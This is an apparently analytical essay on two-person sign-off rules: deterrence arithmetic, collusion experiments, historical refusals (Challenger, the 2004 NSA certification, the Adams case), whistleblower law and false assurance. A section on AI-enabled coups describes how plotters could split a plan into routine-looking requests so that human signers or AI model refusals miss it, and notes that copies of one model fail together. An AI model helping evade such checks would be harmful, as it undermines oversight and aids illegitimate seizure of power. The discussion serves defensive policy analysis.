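An employee who wants to steal from a company, or look up an ex-partner in a police database, runs a greater risk if a colleague must approve the payment or search. Many organisations therefore apply a two-person rule to sensitive actions, as armed forces do with nuclear launches. Anti-corruption bodies call this the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, looked for and found no evidence that it worked, although it was already one of these bodies' most prominent recommendations.

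The case for the rule as a deterrent goes like this:

1. The misuse cannot go ahead unless a second person approves it.
2. The second person is not part of the plan.
3. The wrongdoer believes that the second person might notice something wrong, or give evidence about it later.
4. Exposure is likely enough, and would cost the wrongdoer enough, to outweigh the gain.
5. The wrongdoer therefore doesn't try.

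Requiring a second person to sign off can deter a thief because the signer becomes a witness. Even someone who approves everything unread can tell an investigator who brought the request and what they said about it. This differs from the self-screening that search warrants may encourage, because a thief already knows that the request is improper. The thief will invent a good reason for it and loses little if it is refused, so a form or a quick review is not much of an obstacle.

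A checkpoint can't deter people who can avoid it. FBI staff, apparently without bad intent, used a filter whose searches nobody counted, and a thief would look for that kind of gap. A clerk who needs a second signature for payments above $10,000 can instead make three payments of $9,000. A colleague who shares a password, or signs a stack of blank forms before going on holiday, lets one person act alone.

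### How much risk is enough

The economist Gary Becker's model of crime, which Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, use as a benchmark, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If *G* is the gain from misuse, *L* the cost of exposure to the wrongdoer and *p* the chance of exposure as the wrongdoer sees it, misuse doesn't pay when

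*p* × *L* > *G*

A second signer can deter theft even if they would miss most attempts. Suppose a thief would lose ten times as much if exposed as they would gain from the theft. A thief who weighs the odds will be deterred if they believe the chance of exposure is above 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is half the gain, so the theft is worthwhile. If requiring a second signature raises the chance to 15%, the expected loss is one and a half times the gain, and the theft is no longer worthwhile.

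That makes poor reviewers more useful than their catch rates suggest. The 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers is very poor for a filter but would be enough to deter this thief. However, this comparison overstates how well the testers would deter theft, because refusing a command is not the same as reporting it, and nobody had tried to disguise the planted commands.

Misuse is exposed only if the signer notices it and reports it, and someone then acts on the report. GI ACE's *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), from an anti-corruption research programme, describes a bribery game that includes the last two steps. A monitor has to pay to report an attempted bribe, and a report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. At that 50% rate, a signer who notices 40% of misuse and reports half of what they notice creates an overall risk of 0.4 × 0.5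 × 0.5, or 10%, which only just matches the thief's gain.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of exposure. If the penalty is only twice the gain, because the thief is about to leave the country or has a boss who will cover up the theft, the chance of exposure has to exceed 50% to deter the theft.

A signer who samples 5% of requests will probably read at least one of a thief's twenty bad ones, but the thief also collects more money with each theft. If every theft carries a 5% risk of a penalty worth ten times that theft, even the twentieth is worthwhile for the thief. But if investigators can use the audit trail to find the earlier thefts, and the penalty is ten times the total, the third theft carries a 5% risk of losing thirty times its value. A sensible thief would therefore stop at two.

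### More signers, and who chooses them

Five signers who would each report the misuse with 10% probability, independently of one another, give a chance of exposure of

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

The calculation depends heavily on the five signers acting independently. If they all see the same misleading summary, they will probably all miss the problem, and the chance that anyone reports it stays near 10%. People may also look less carefully when they know that four others are signing. If that reduces each signer's chance of reporting to 2%, the chance that at least one of the five reports is 9.6%, slightly lower than with one signer who felt responsible.

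The deterrent fails when the wrongdoer picks the signers. Suppose one employee in five would report the misuse half the time and the others never would. The average is still 10%, so five signers drawn at random from a large staff still give about a 41% chance that someone reports it. A thief who knows the office will choose five people who never report anything, and the chance falls to zero. The five signatures look more reassuring than one but add no deterrence. Utah police officers who held back applications until a more favourable judge came on shift chose their signer in much the same way, though they need not have been criminals.

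Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulate matter, when 59% were. For two years, at some of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-check some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

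This is the best real-world support here for the deterrence argument, because the plants had money at stake and changed their behavior once they could no longer count on a favorable report. But random assignment would have achieved little if every available auditor had signed without looking. These auditors took measurements, and the re-checks gave them a reason to do so properly.

### When the signer shares the gain

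The thief may also offer the signer a share. Schikora studied such bribes in a ten-round game with a briber and an official. In each round the briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the offer, accept it and do nothing in return, or accept it and deliver a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity.

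In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the corrupt option failed, so either official could veto it.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two such officials had decided independently, only about 6% of deals would have gone through. Instead, pairs completed 47% of deals when each official received a full bribe and 42% when they split one. Many pairs disagreed at first, but 73% of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal when each official got a full bribe, and 53% did when they shared one. Only about 12% of the statements in their chats mentioned the harm to others, while more than half discussed how to keep the briber paying.

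These figures may exaggerate how far a second official corrupts the first, because a deal also counted as failed when a single official took the bribe and did nothing in return. Schikora attributes the result to pairs being better at working out that a satisfied briber would pay again. If so, the second official mainly made corruption more dependable, and the public still loses 24 units each time a deal succeeds.

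Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found something similar with dice. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, then did the same. Nobody could check the rolls. In the main version, both earned money only if the two numbers matched, and a higher match paid more. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the experimenters varied how they paid the second player.

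| Who reported the rolls, and for what pay | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Honest players (expected) | 3.3 |
| A pair, with the second player on a fixed €1 | 8.3 |
| One person reporting both rolls | 11.0 |
| A pair, with €1 for the second player after any match | 12.2 |
| A pair, with both earning the value of the match | 16.3 |

When both players earned the same, half of the second players claimed a match in all 20 rounds. These included all five whose partner had claimed a six every time, and five of the other fifteen. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people treat a partner's blatant lying as an invitation to join in. They got similar results when they repeated the equal-pay and fixed-pay versions in Britain, and doubling the stakes made no difference.

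It seems that the signer should not share in the proceeds. A sales manager whose bonus depends on a contract, for example, is a poor choice to approve it. But a fixed wage didn't make the second players honest, since they still reported more than twice as many matches as they should have. The wider evidence on pay is also weaker. When Leib and colleagues combined many such studies, they found no significant difference between groups whose members were paid equally and groups whose members were not. However, their comparison combined several kinds of unequal pay, including some that gave the second player a strong reason to lie.

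### From the laboratory to the office

Results vary a good deal with the setting. The two-person rule did better in a bribery game where the briber, not the official, needed a partner's agreement. It had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when people played repeatedly. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the dice experiment in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and also stressed that context matters.

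The broadest evidence comes from Leib and colleagues, who cover 123 experimental conditions and 10,923 people. They score each group on a scale where 0% means an honest report and 100% means the group took everything it could by lying. The average was 46.5% in laboratories but 12.7% in the field, which mostly meant similar games played outside a laboratory. The gap narrowed but remained large when they adjusted for other differences between the studies. So the most quoted laboratory figures probably overstate how dishonest people in general are.

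Groups also lied less when the lie hurt a third party, as most workplace misuse does, but this result came from games in which everyone decides at the same time. In games where one person acts and another then responds, which are the closest to a sign-off, harm to third parties made no significant difference.

Who the partners are may matter more. In one experiment that Leib and colleagues include, researchers first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule-breakers scored 40.7%, compared with 15.7% for pairs of rule-followers. An organisation could use this finding to choose its signers, but a thief who can choose a co-signer could use it too.

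The larger problem with applying these games to workplaces is that Leib and colleagues included only studies without detection or punishment, and Schikora's officials were anonymous and could not report one another. The games therefore show how a partner affects honesty when nobody has anything to fear. They provide very little evidence on whether fear of exposure deters people, which is what matters for a two-person rule.

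The experiments also leave out the most dangerous step in a real conspiracy, recruiting an accomplice. The experimenter pairs two strangers and gives them a joint chance to cheat, so neither has to suggest it to someone who might be shocked. In an office, a thief must first approach a colleague, who may go straight to the boss. A two-person rule can deter people just by forcing them to take that risk.

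A signer who approves requests without reading them removes this risk for the thief, who can get approval by sending a plausible request instead of recruiting an accomplice. The experiments on collusion are therefore less relevant to such a signer than to a careful one, who would have to be bribed.

Letting the signer report the wrongdoer should help, but it can backfire once the signer is involved. In *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), either side of a corrupt deal could report it. When both sides faced the same punishment, being able to report also made corrupt deals more stable, perhaps because each side could threaten the other. Treating the official more leniently offset this effect. A signer who has carelessly approved one fraudulent payment may be in a similar position, because reporting the thief means admitting to not having read the file.

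Protection from retaliation also has a drawback. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found that it led to more reports of misconduct, but that baseless claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. If a thief expects investigators to ignore most reports, the risk of an additional report won't be much of a deterrent.

### Many hands

Someone who wants to seize control of a country needs much more help than a thief does. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need for help has been an important obstacle to coups, and that AI could remove it by doing the work of people who might have refused. Davidson discusses the paper on the AXRP podcast in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

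Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, contains the same argument. People trying to take power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

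A two-person rule that relies on later investigation works much better against embezzlement than against coups, because a successful coup plotter may end up in charge of the courts and escape punishment. Only the risk of exposure beforehand, or of a refusal that stops the plan, can deter such a plotter.

Governments could try to make plots harder again by requiring human signatures on what military or administrative AI systems do. If a plot needed 200 signatures, and each signer independently had a 1% chance of recognising it and raising the alarm in time, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The plotters would face a serious risk even though almost every signer would fail to raise the alarm in time.

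But the 1% figure depends on signers having some idea of what they are approving. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, while someone asked to approve a software update to 400 vehicles can't see what the vehicles will later do. Plotters who control the system can divide the plan into requests that look routine. If each signer's chance of recognising the plan falls to one in ten thousand, the chance that at least one of 200 signers recognises it is about 2%, so the same number of people would be a much smaller obstacle.

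Signers also have less power than the people AI would replace. Soldiers who stay in their barracks deprive a coup of its army, but a signer who refuses withholds only permission. Whoever runs the system may be able to reassign the request to someone more willing to sign, or switch off the requirement. So requiring signatures helps only if someone outside the plotters' control can block changes to the rule.

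Signers who don't understand the requests they approve could still obstruct a coup if they heard it was under way and stopped signing. A signer whom the news can reach therefore offers some protection, unlike an automatic signer. How much protection depends on whether the news arrives before the last signature, and AI systems could shorten the time available.

Refusal by the AI itself avoids some of these weaknesses, because a model can read every request it receives. But it has its own version of the fragment problem. The constitution's absolute ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power applies mainly to flagrant cases, and Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to an outcome that its absolute rules are meant to prevent. Copies of one model also don't provide independent checks, so a disguise that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. But if the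 model reliably recognises the plan, the plotters can't get around its refusal by trying another copy. Using models from several developers would add some independence, provided that the plotters can't choose which model receives which task.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticises the constitution for dwelling on the dangers of centralised power while neglecting those of decentralisation, such as governments that can't act or coordinate. This concern also applies to requiring a second signer, since each extra person who can block a coup may also be able to block an evacuation or a lawful order. Signers need to understand a request to have a chance of telling these apart.

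More signatures therefore do little to restore the old check if each signer sees only a fragment of the operation. A government would probably gain more from showing a few independent signers the whole operation, including who ordered it and what the combined pieces will do, than from collecting another 200 approvals for individual pieces.

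## Refusing to sign: openings for dissent and whistleblowing

An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe can say so without a checkpoint, but has to pick a moment, find somebody who will listen and start an argument. If the engineer stays silent, the launch goes ahead. When the launch needs the engineer's signature, the organisation has to ask for it, and silence stops the launch. Other people can also notice a missing signature and ask about it, which they can't do with a doubt the engineer has kept private.

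Refusing means withholding the signature while staying in the job, so the signer can refuse again. Resigning attracts more attention, but it gives up that power and lets whoever wanted the signature fill the vacancy. An objector can also take the matter to someone more senior, or report it to a regulator, a court or a journalist. In three well-documented American cases, people who would not sign used most of these options, with mixed results.

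### The Challenger launch, 1986

Allan McDonald directed the space shuttle booster project at Morton Thiokol, the NASA contractor that made the rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986 he was at the Kennedy Space Center, where the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight.

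George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said on a conference call that he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch, but would not launch over its objection. The contractor's agreement was therefore a real checkpoint. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, took about thirty, and came back recommending launch. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, with a signature.

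McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that he had expected to be the one to sign, as the company's senior representative at the site, and had said he wouldn't. His supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed in Utah and faxed the page to Florida. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Later accounts make the refusal sound more like a formal veto, but NASA may never have needed McDonald's signature. KPBS (2021) describes his job as signing an official form, and says he believed that refusing put his career at risk. In 1986, however, he testified that a written sign-off at that stage was not normal. He also said that nobody had overruled him, because he thought the engineers in Utah should decide. Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, denied knowing that anyone had asked McDonald to sign, and said that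 Kilminster signed all such documents.

The need for Thiokol's approval delayed the launch decision by half an hour and gave the engineers another chance to argue, but their objections didn't reach higher management. While waiting for the fax, McDonald urged the NASA managers with him to cancel because of the seals, the ice on the launch pad and a storm that was driving away the booster recovery ships. Mulloy told his superior about the ships but not about the dispute with Thiokol, which he considered settled. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

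Thiokol's new recommendation to launch carried only one signature, although the company was divided. When a NASA manager asked on the call whether anyone disagreed with it, nobody spoke. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued hard against launching, testified that his managers never polled him. If the form had also required the engineers' signatures, somebody would have had to ask him for his.

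According to GPB, McDonald was later sitting in a closed hearing of the commission when a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition. McDonald raised his hand and said that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol demoted him, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it gave him the job of redesigning the boosters.

McDonald did not treat sign-off as a formality. He had worked at Thiokol for 26 years and spent that evening disputing test data. The routine paperwork is better evidence of empty sign-offs. Kilminster had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings, and the rest of the readiness documents, several inches of them, didn't mention them either.

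### The surveillance programme, 2004

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications without court orders. The authorisation expired about every 45 days, and before each renewal the attorney general certified that it was lawful. No law required this certification, but the White House wanted it, partly to reassure the NSA and the cooperating private companies.

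For two years, signing the certificate was little more than a formality. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, signed the first one on the day he learned of the programme. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions behind it, and the White House let almost nobody else in the department see them. After Yoo left in 2003, two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found that the opinions misdescribed some of the surveillance and left out an important part of the law. They told Ashcroft and later his new deputy, James Comey. Ashcroft kept signing while they worked on a new analysis, but the department then had to decide whether to sign the renewal due on 11 March 2004.

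| March 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | Ashcroft agrees with Comey about the legal problems, then falls seriously ill; Comey soon takes over his duties |
| 6 | Goldsmith and Philbin tell the White House that some activities should stop |
| 9 | The White House asks for a 30-day extension; Goldsmith refuses, and Comey says he can't support renewal without changes |
| 10 | Two White House officials take the papers to Ashcroft in intensive care; he objects to the programme and says Comey is in charge |
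| 11 | Bush renews the programme with a certificate from his own lawyer, Alberto Gonzales |
| 12 | Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, speak to Bush separately; Mueller says he may resign |
| 17 | Bush decides to modify some activities and end others |

The refusal did not stop the renewal, because Gonzales could sign instead. History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* adds that Bush tried to authorise parts of the programme retroactively, which did not satisfy the officials who were threatening to resign. Bush could replace one signature in a day, but replacing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year would have been much harder. The threat may not have been the only reason he gave way. Comey left their meeting thinking that Bush's staff had not fully told the president about the legal objections,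 so the refusal may have worked partly by making him aware of them.

The refusal brought in a judge but did not permanently end the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacts whom). EFF, a digital rights group, says that Bush withdrew the authority for this collection on 19 March and that the NSA had a week to stop. The agency then relied on an order from the secret surveillance court.

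Of the three cases, this one gives the most reason to hope that even empty sign-offs can be useful. Ashcroft behaved like a reachable signer, approving the programme on very little information until he got a credible warning. His signature mattered because it gave Philbin and Goldsmith one person to persuade and a deadline. But a signature and a deadline were not enough on their own. In the programme's early years, CIA directors had to sign a memo on terrorist threats before each renewal, and none of them ever withheld their signature.

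Outsiders knew none of this until the *New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005. An unusual approval rule had helped to expose it. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the newspaper, later told *Newsweek* that he had grown suspicious because only the attorney general could sign certain wiretap applications, which then went only to the surveillance court's chief judge.

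### The New York mayor's case, 2025

On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to ask a court to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. The government would keep the right to charge him again. The reasons given in the eventual motion included "appearances of impropriety" and interference with the mayor's ability to govern (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2025). Bove did not dispute the evidence against Adams.

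In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), Sassoon told Attorney General Pam Bondi that she could not in good faith argue for dismissing the charges against Mayor Eric Adams. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration enforcement in return for dismissal. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider. One of Adams's lawyers called the allegation of a deal "a total lie", according to ABC News' *DOJ files motion to dismiss charges in Mayor Eric Adams' case*.

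Bove accepted her resignation and put the case's prosecutors on leave, according to *It Was Never Going to Be Me*, an article published by Georgetown's law school. He moved the case to Washington, where more officials resigned. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC* reports that one of them left after being asked to take over the case.

On 14 February Bove told the remaining lawyers in the department's anti-corruption section to choose someone to file the motion. The Independent, citing Reuters, says he gave them an hour to choose or be fired. KION reports that he made no explicit threat, but that the earlier resignations had made the stakes clear. The lawyers considered resigning together, then mostly agreed to pick one person. Edward Sullivan signed, reportedly to take the pressure off his colleagues. Bove and another official, Antoinette Bacon,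 also signed. Michigan Public (2025) called the week's departures the department's biggest mass resignation in recent memory.

The need for a signature delayed the motion by four days and produced a detailed public account of the objections to it. The requirement also affected who had to defend the decision. In *S.D.N.Y. U.S. Attorney Resigns Over The Eric Adams Case*, the legal commentator David Lat argued that refusals would stop President Trump from claiming that career prosecutors had dropped the case. Sullivan was a career prosecutor, so his signature partly undercut that argument. But Bove had to argue for the motion alone at the hearing before the judge, as Bower (2025) reported in *A Lone Bove in Federal Court*.

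The motion also needed the court's permission. In April, Judge Dale Ho (2025) wrote in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* that "everything here smacks of a bargain" and found no evidence that the original prosecutors had improper motives. He said a court can send a case back if an individual prosecutor wants to drop it for bad reasons, but it can't make the Justice Department prosecute anyone. So he dismissed the case permanently, which stopped the government from using the charges as leverage over the mayor. The resignations contributed little to this outcome, because Ho relied heavily on the department's own explanations and Adams himself had asked for a permanent dismissal.

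Sassoon knew the case well and had proposed adding a charge, so we can learn little from her refusal about signers who don't read. Sullivan's signature is more relevant, because a lawyer who signs within hours to protect colleagues may not endorse the motion, and nobody can tell that from the signed page.

Refusing to sign isn't always right. Bondi's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, said that disobeying a direct command was further proof of the prosecutors' bad motives. Ho's findings count against that claim in this case, but an elected government is entitled to set priorities, and a required signature also lets officials resist a policy merely because they dislike it.

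### What a refusal needs

In each case the asker found another signer within days. Suppose each eligible signer would refuse with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the asker can approach *n* of them. The chance that the request fails is

*p*ⁿ

If four in five potential signers would refuse, a rule that names one signer stops the request 80% of the time. With ten eligible signers, the chance that all of them refuse is about 11%. If there were no limit on how many people could be asked, the asker would still meet four refusals on average before finding a willing signer, and each refusal is a chance for somebody else to hear of the problem. These figures assume that refusals are independent, but real ones aren't. Sassoon's example may have encouraged others to refuse, while Bove's pressure on the section discouraged refusal.

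Organisations could make each refusal more useful by attaching it to the request, so that the next signer and the final decision-maker both see it. Under this rule, NASA's top managers would have received Kilminster's fax with McDonald's objection attached.

An official can also avoid a refusal by never making the request. Hagan Scotten's *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney* corrected a claim that he had refused to file the motion in the Adams case. Sassoon had not asked him to, he wrote, so he "never had an opportunity to refuse". He could only resign. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2026) noted that the Justice Department alone had moved to dismiss another case, although it had not formally taken the case over from local prosecutors. Whatever the reason, prosecutors can't withhold approval when headquarters doesn't need their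 signatures.

Signers usually risk more by refusing than by approving, and the people who refused in all three cases were senior and could probably find other work. A junior clerk may need legal protection to take the same risk, and also needs to find out that something is wrong before signing. We hear about these cases because people refused, and nobody has counted the officials who had similar doubts and signed.

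### Does signing make people compliant?

One objection to routine sign-offs is that they make signers less willing to refuse, because each approval gets them used to saying yes and adds to the record they have to defend.

The Challenger record supports this. From July 1985, a restriction imposed because of O-ring damage barred the shuttle from flying unless somebody waived it. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and by January 1986 he was challenging Thiokol to justify a new temperature limit after 24 successful launches. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, testified that he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove the boosters would fail, when they normally had to prove the boosters were safe.

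Past approvals can also be used against the signer. The authorisation that Bush signed on 11 March 2004 declared that Attorney General John Ashcroft had already approved the disputed activities by certifying earlier versions. Ashcroft complained because he hadn't understood what he was certifying, and the White House dropped that statement from later versions.

But people who had signed routinely could still refuse. Ashcroft had been signing for more than two years when he objected, and McDonald had regularly approved booster parts with defects as fit for flight. Newcomers seem to have mattered more. Goldsmith had been in his post for five months, Comey for about three, and Sassoon had been running her office for three weeks, so none of them had to disown a long series of their own approvals. Rotating signers might therefore preserve some willingness to refuse, though newcomers also know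 less about what is normal, and three cases are too few to prove the point.

### Protection for people at AI companies

An AI company may not require its safety staff to sign off on a release. If executives make the decision after hearing advice, a researcher who objects has to start a protest rather than just refuse to sign. Legal protection for whistleblowers then matters more, and until recently little of it was specific to AI.

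California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

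The law also protects employees who report a violation of SB 53, which a large developer violates if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer promises in its framework that a named group will approve each release, an employee can report a skipped approval without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The protection doesn't extend to contractors or people who go to the press, and it doesn't cover refusing to sign. An older section of California's labour code forbids punishing employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but it doesn't protect a signer who refuses because a lawful release seems reckless.

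In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Under the Act, EU whistleblower law would protect them from retaliation only from August 2026, so anonymity was their main protection for the first months. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of serious dangers to the public even where no law has been broken.

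An approval step has led to at least one disclosure about an AI company. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review major models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, had asked for proof that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features and found that it had approved only one.

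Nobody in either case needed to show that the product was unsafe. The rule made the complaint simple, because the board had either approved or it had not. This would hold even for a board that approved everything, although a company with such a board would have little reason to skip its approval.

Kokotajlo had also refused to sign an agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff, in which they promised not to criticise the company. Those who didn't sign risked losing valuable shares. After *Vox* reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take anyone's shares.

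### When a false sign-off becomes a legal claim

If the federal government is paying, an untrue sign-off can give an employee a reason to sue. The False Claims Act lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf against a company that has cheated it. A claim based on a false certification has four parts:

1. The company asked the government for money.
2. It stated that it had met some requirement, or implied this by leaving out that it hadn't.
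3. The statement was false, and the company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the possibility.
4. The requirement was important to the government's decision to pay.

Suppose an agency pays a contractor to process benefit claims with AI, on condition that a trained person reviews every refusal. The reviewers approve each refusal in two seconds, and the contractor certifies that they reviewed them all. The False Claims Act allows an employee who knows this to file a lawsuit under seal, which gives the government time to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If the missing reviews cost the agency $2 million, the contractor owes three times that, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. The employee would receive $900,000 to $1.5 million of the $6 million if the government takes over, and up to $1.8 million if it doesn't. The Act also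 protects the employee from retaliation.

The third part of the test fits empty sign-offs unusually well, because a contractor who certifies reviews without checking whether they happen may be acting recklessly.

The fourth part is harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, this is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. So an employee's case is weaker if the agency knows its contractor's reviewers are rubber-stamping and renews the contract anyway. The right to sue is also being challenged. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private people bring these cases is unconstitutional, although other courts had upheld it.

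Boisjoly tried this route after the Challenger disaster, arguing that Thiokol had falsely certified its boosters. A federal judge in Utah dismissed his case in 1988, reasoning that the launch recommendation was an engineering judgement, not a false statement of fact. The fax Kilminster signed listed the engineers' worries about the cold before recommending launch. A certificate that says "a trained person reviewed this file" would be much easier to prove false.

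## False assurance: how an empty sign-off can add risk

If a contractor certifies reviews that never happened, the agency that pays for them loses money. The agency may also stop checking refused claims itself, because it thinks a trained person has already looked at them. Claimants are then worse off than if nobody had promised a review.

This is false assurance, and it has three parts:

1. A checkpoint leads someone to believe that a person has checked an action, or has checked it more thoroughly than they did.
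2. That belief is wrong.
3. Someone takes more risk because of it, for example by buying a faulty system, dropping another safeguard or skipping an investigation.

If everybody in an office knows that the manager signs expense claims without reading them, the signature wastes time but misleads nobody. If a company would have launched a faulty product without the sign-off, the sign-off did no extra harm, even if the directors believed in it.

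Suppose a bank is willing to lose a certain amount to bad payments, and relaxes its other rules until it expects to lose that much. It believes that its signer stops a share *ĉ* of bad payments, but the true share is *c*. Then

actual loss ÷ intended loss = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *ĉ*)

If the bank believes the signer stops 90% of losses, it may loosen its other rules until it expects to lose the amount it intended. If the signer stops only 10%, the bank loses nine times that amount. With no signer, it would have kept its other rules tight and lost only the intended amount, so a signer who catches something can still make losses worse. This is close to the worst case, because few organisations adjust their other rules so exactly. A bank that changed nothing else when it hired the signer would cut its losses by 10%.

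A false belief of this kind can last a long time. If one request in a thousand is bad, someone who signs without checking has about a 61% chance of approving 500 in a row with no bad ones among them, and the clean record looks like competence. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar problem with AI systems, which they call "calibration debt". People rely on a system more after each satisfactory result, whether or not they have good reason to, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this trust.

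### Making a faulty system acceptable

Green's main objection to human oversight is that it helps governments adopt algorithms they should reject. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Others give the human overseer a larger role. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some purposes, but only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

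His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments want algorithms because they promise accuracy and consistency, but many of the tools make serious errors, and they cannot adapt to unusual circumstances.
2. Policymakers resolve this conflict by allowing the tools as long as a person oversees each decision.
3. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.
4. The tool therefore keeps its faults, while the agency has permission to use it and less reason to worry about it.

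The evidence is strongest for the third step. Green concluded that the vast majority of research supported it, and that the policies rarely cited any evidence that oversight works. Later experiments mostly support his view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated cases, and incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected their judgements.

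The fourth step is much harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have turned down if it could not have promised human oversight. In some places the law provides the link. If a statute permits a tool only with a human reviewer, hiring one makes the tool legal, whatever anyone believes about the reviewer. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that under the GDPR a company can set up a human review department instead of seriously considering whether to use the technology. Where the law doesn't require a reviewer, Green's claim depends on whether a human's involvement makes people more willing to accept a system.

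### What people think a human adds

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal.

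| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
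| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Adding a human could therefore make an employer's system more attractive by about as much as sparing one in five qualified applicants from a wrongful rejection, and it may cost much less.

The third row is the closest the experiment came to testing a human whose role is partly for show. When the AI screens first, no human sees the applicants it rejects, so no one can rescue them. Yet this version increased support nearly nine-tenths as much as the one in which a human could see every applicant. The small gap between the two stayed about the same when the AI made more mistakes, which is when seeing every applicant should matter most.

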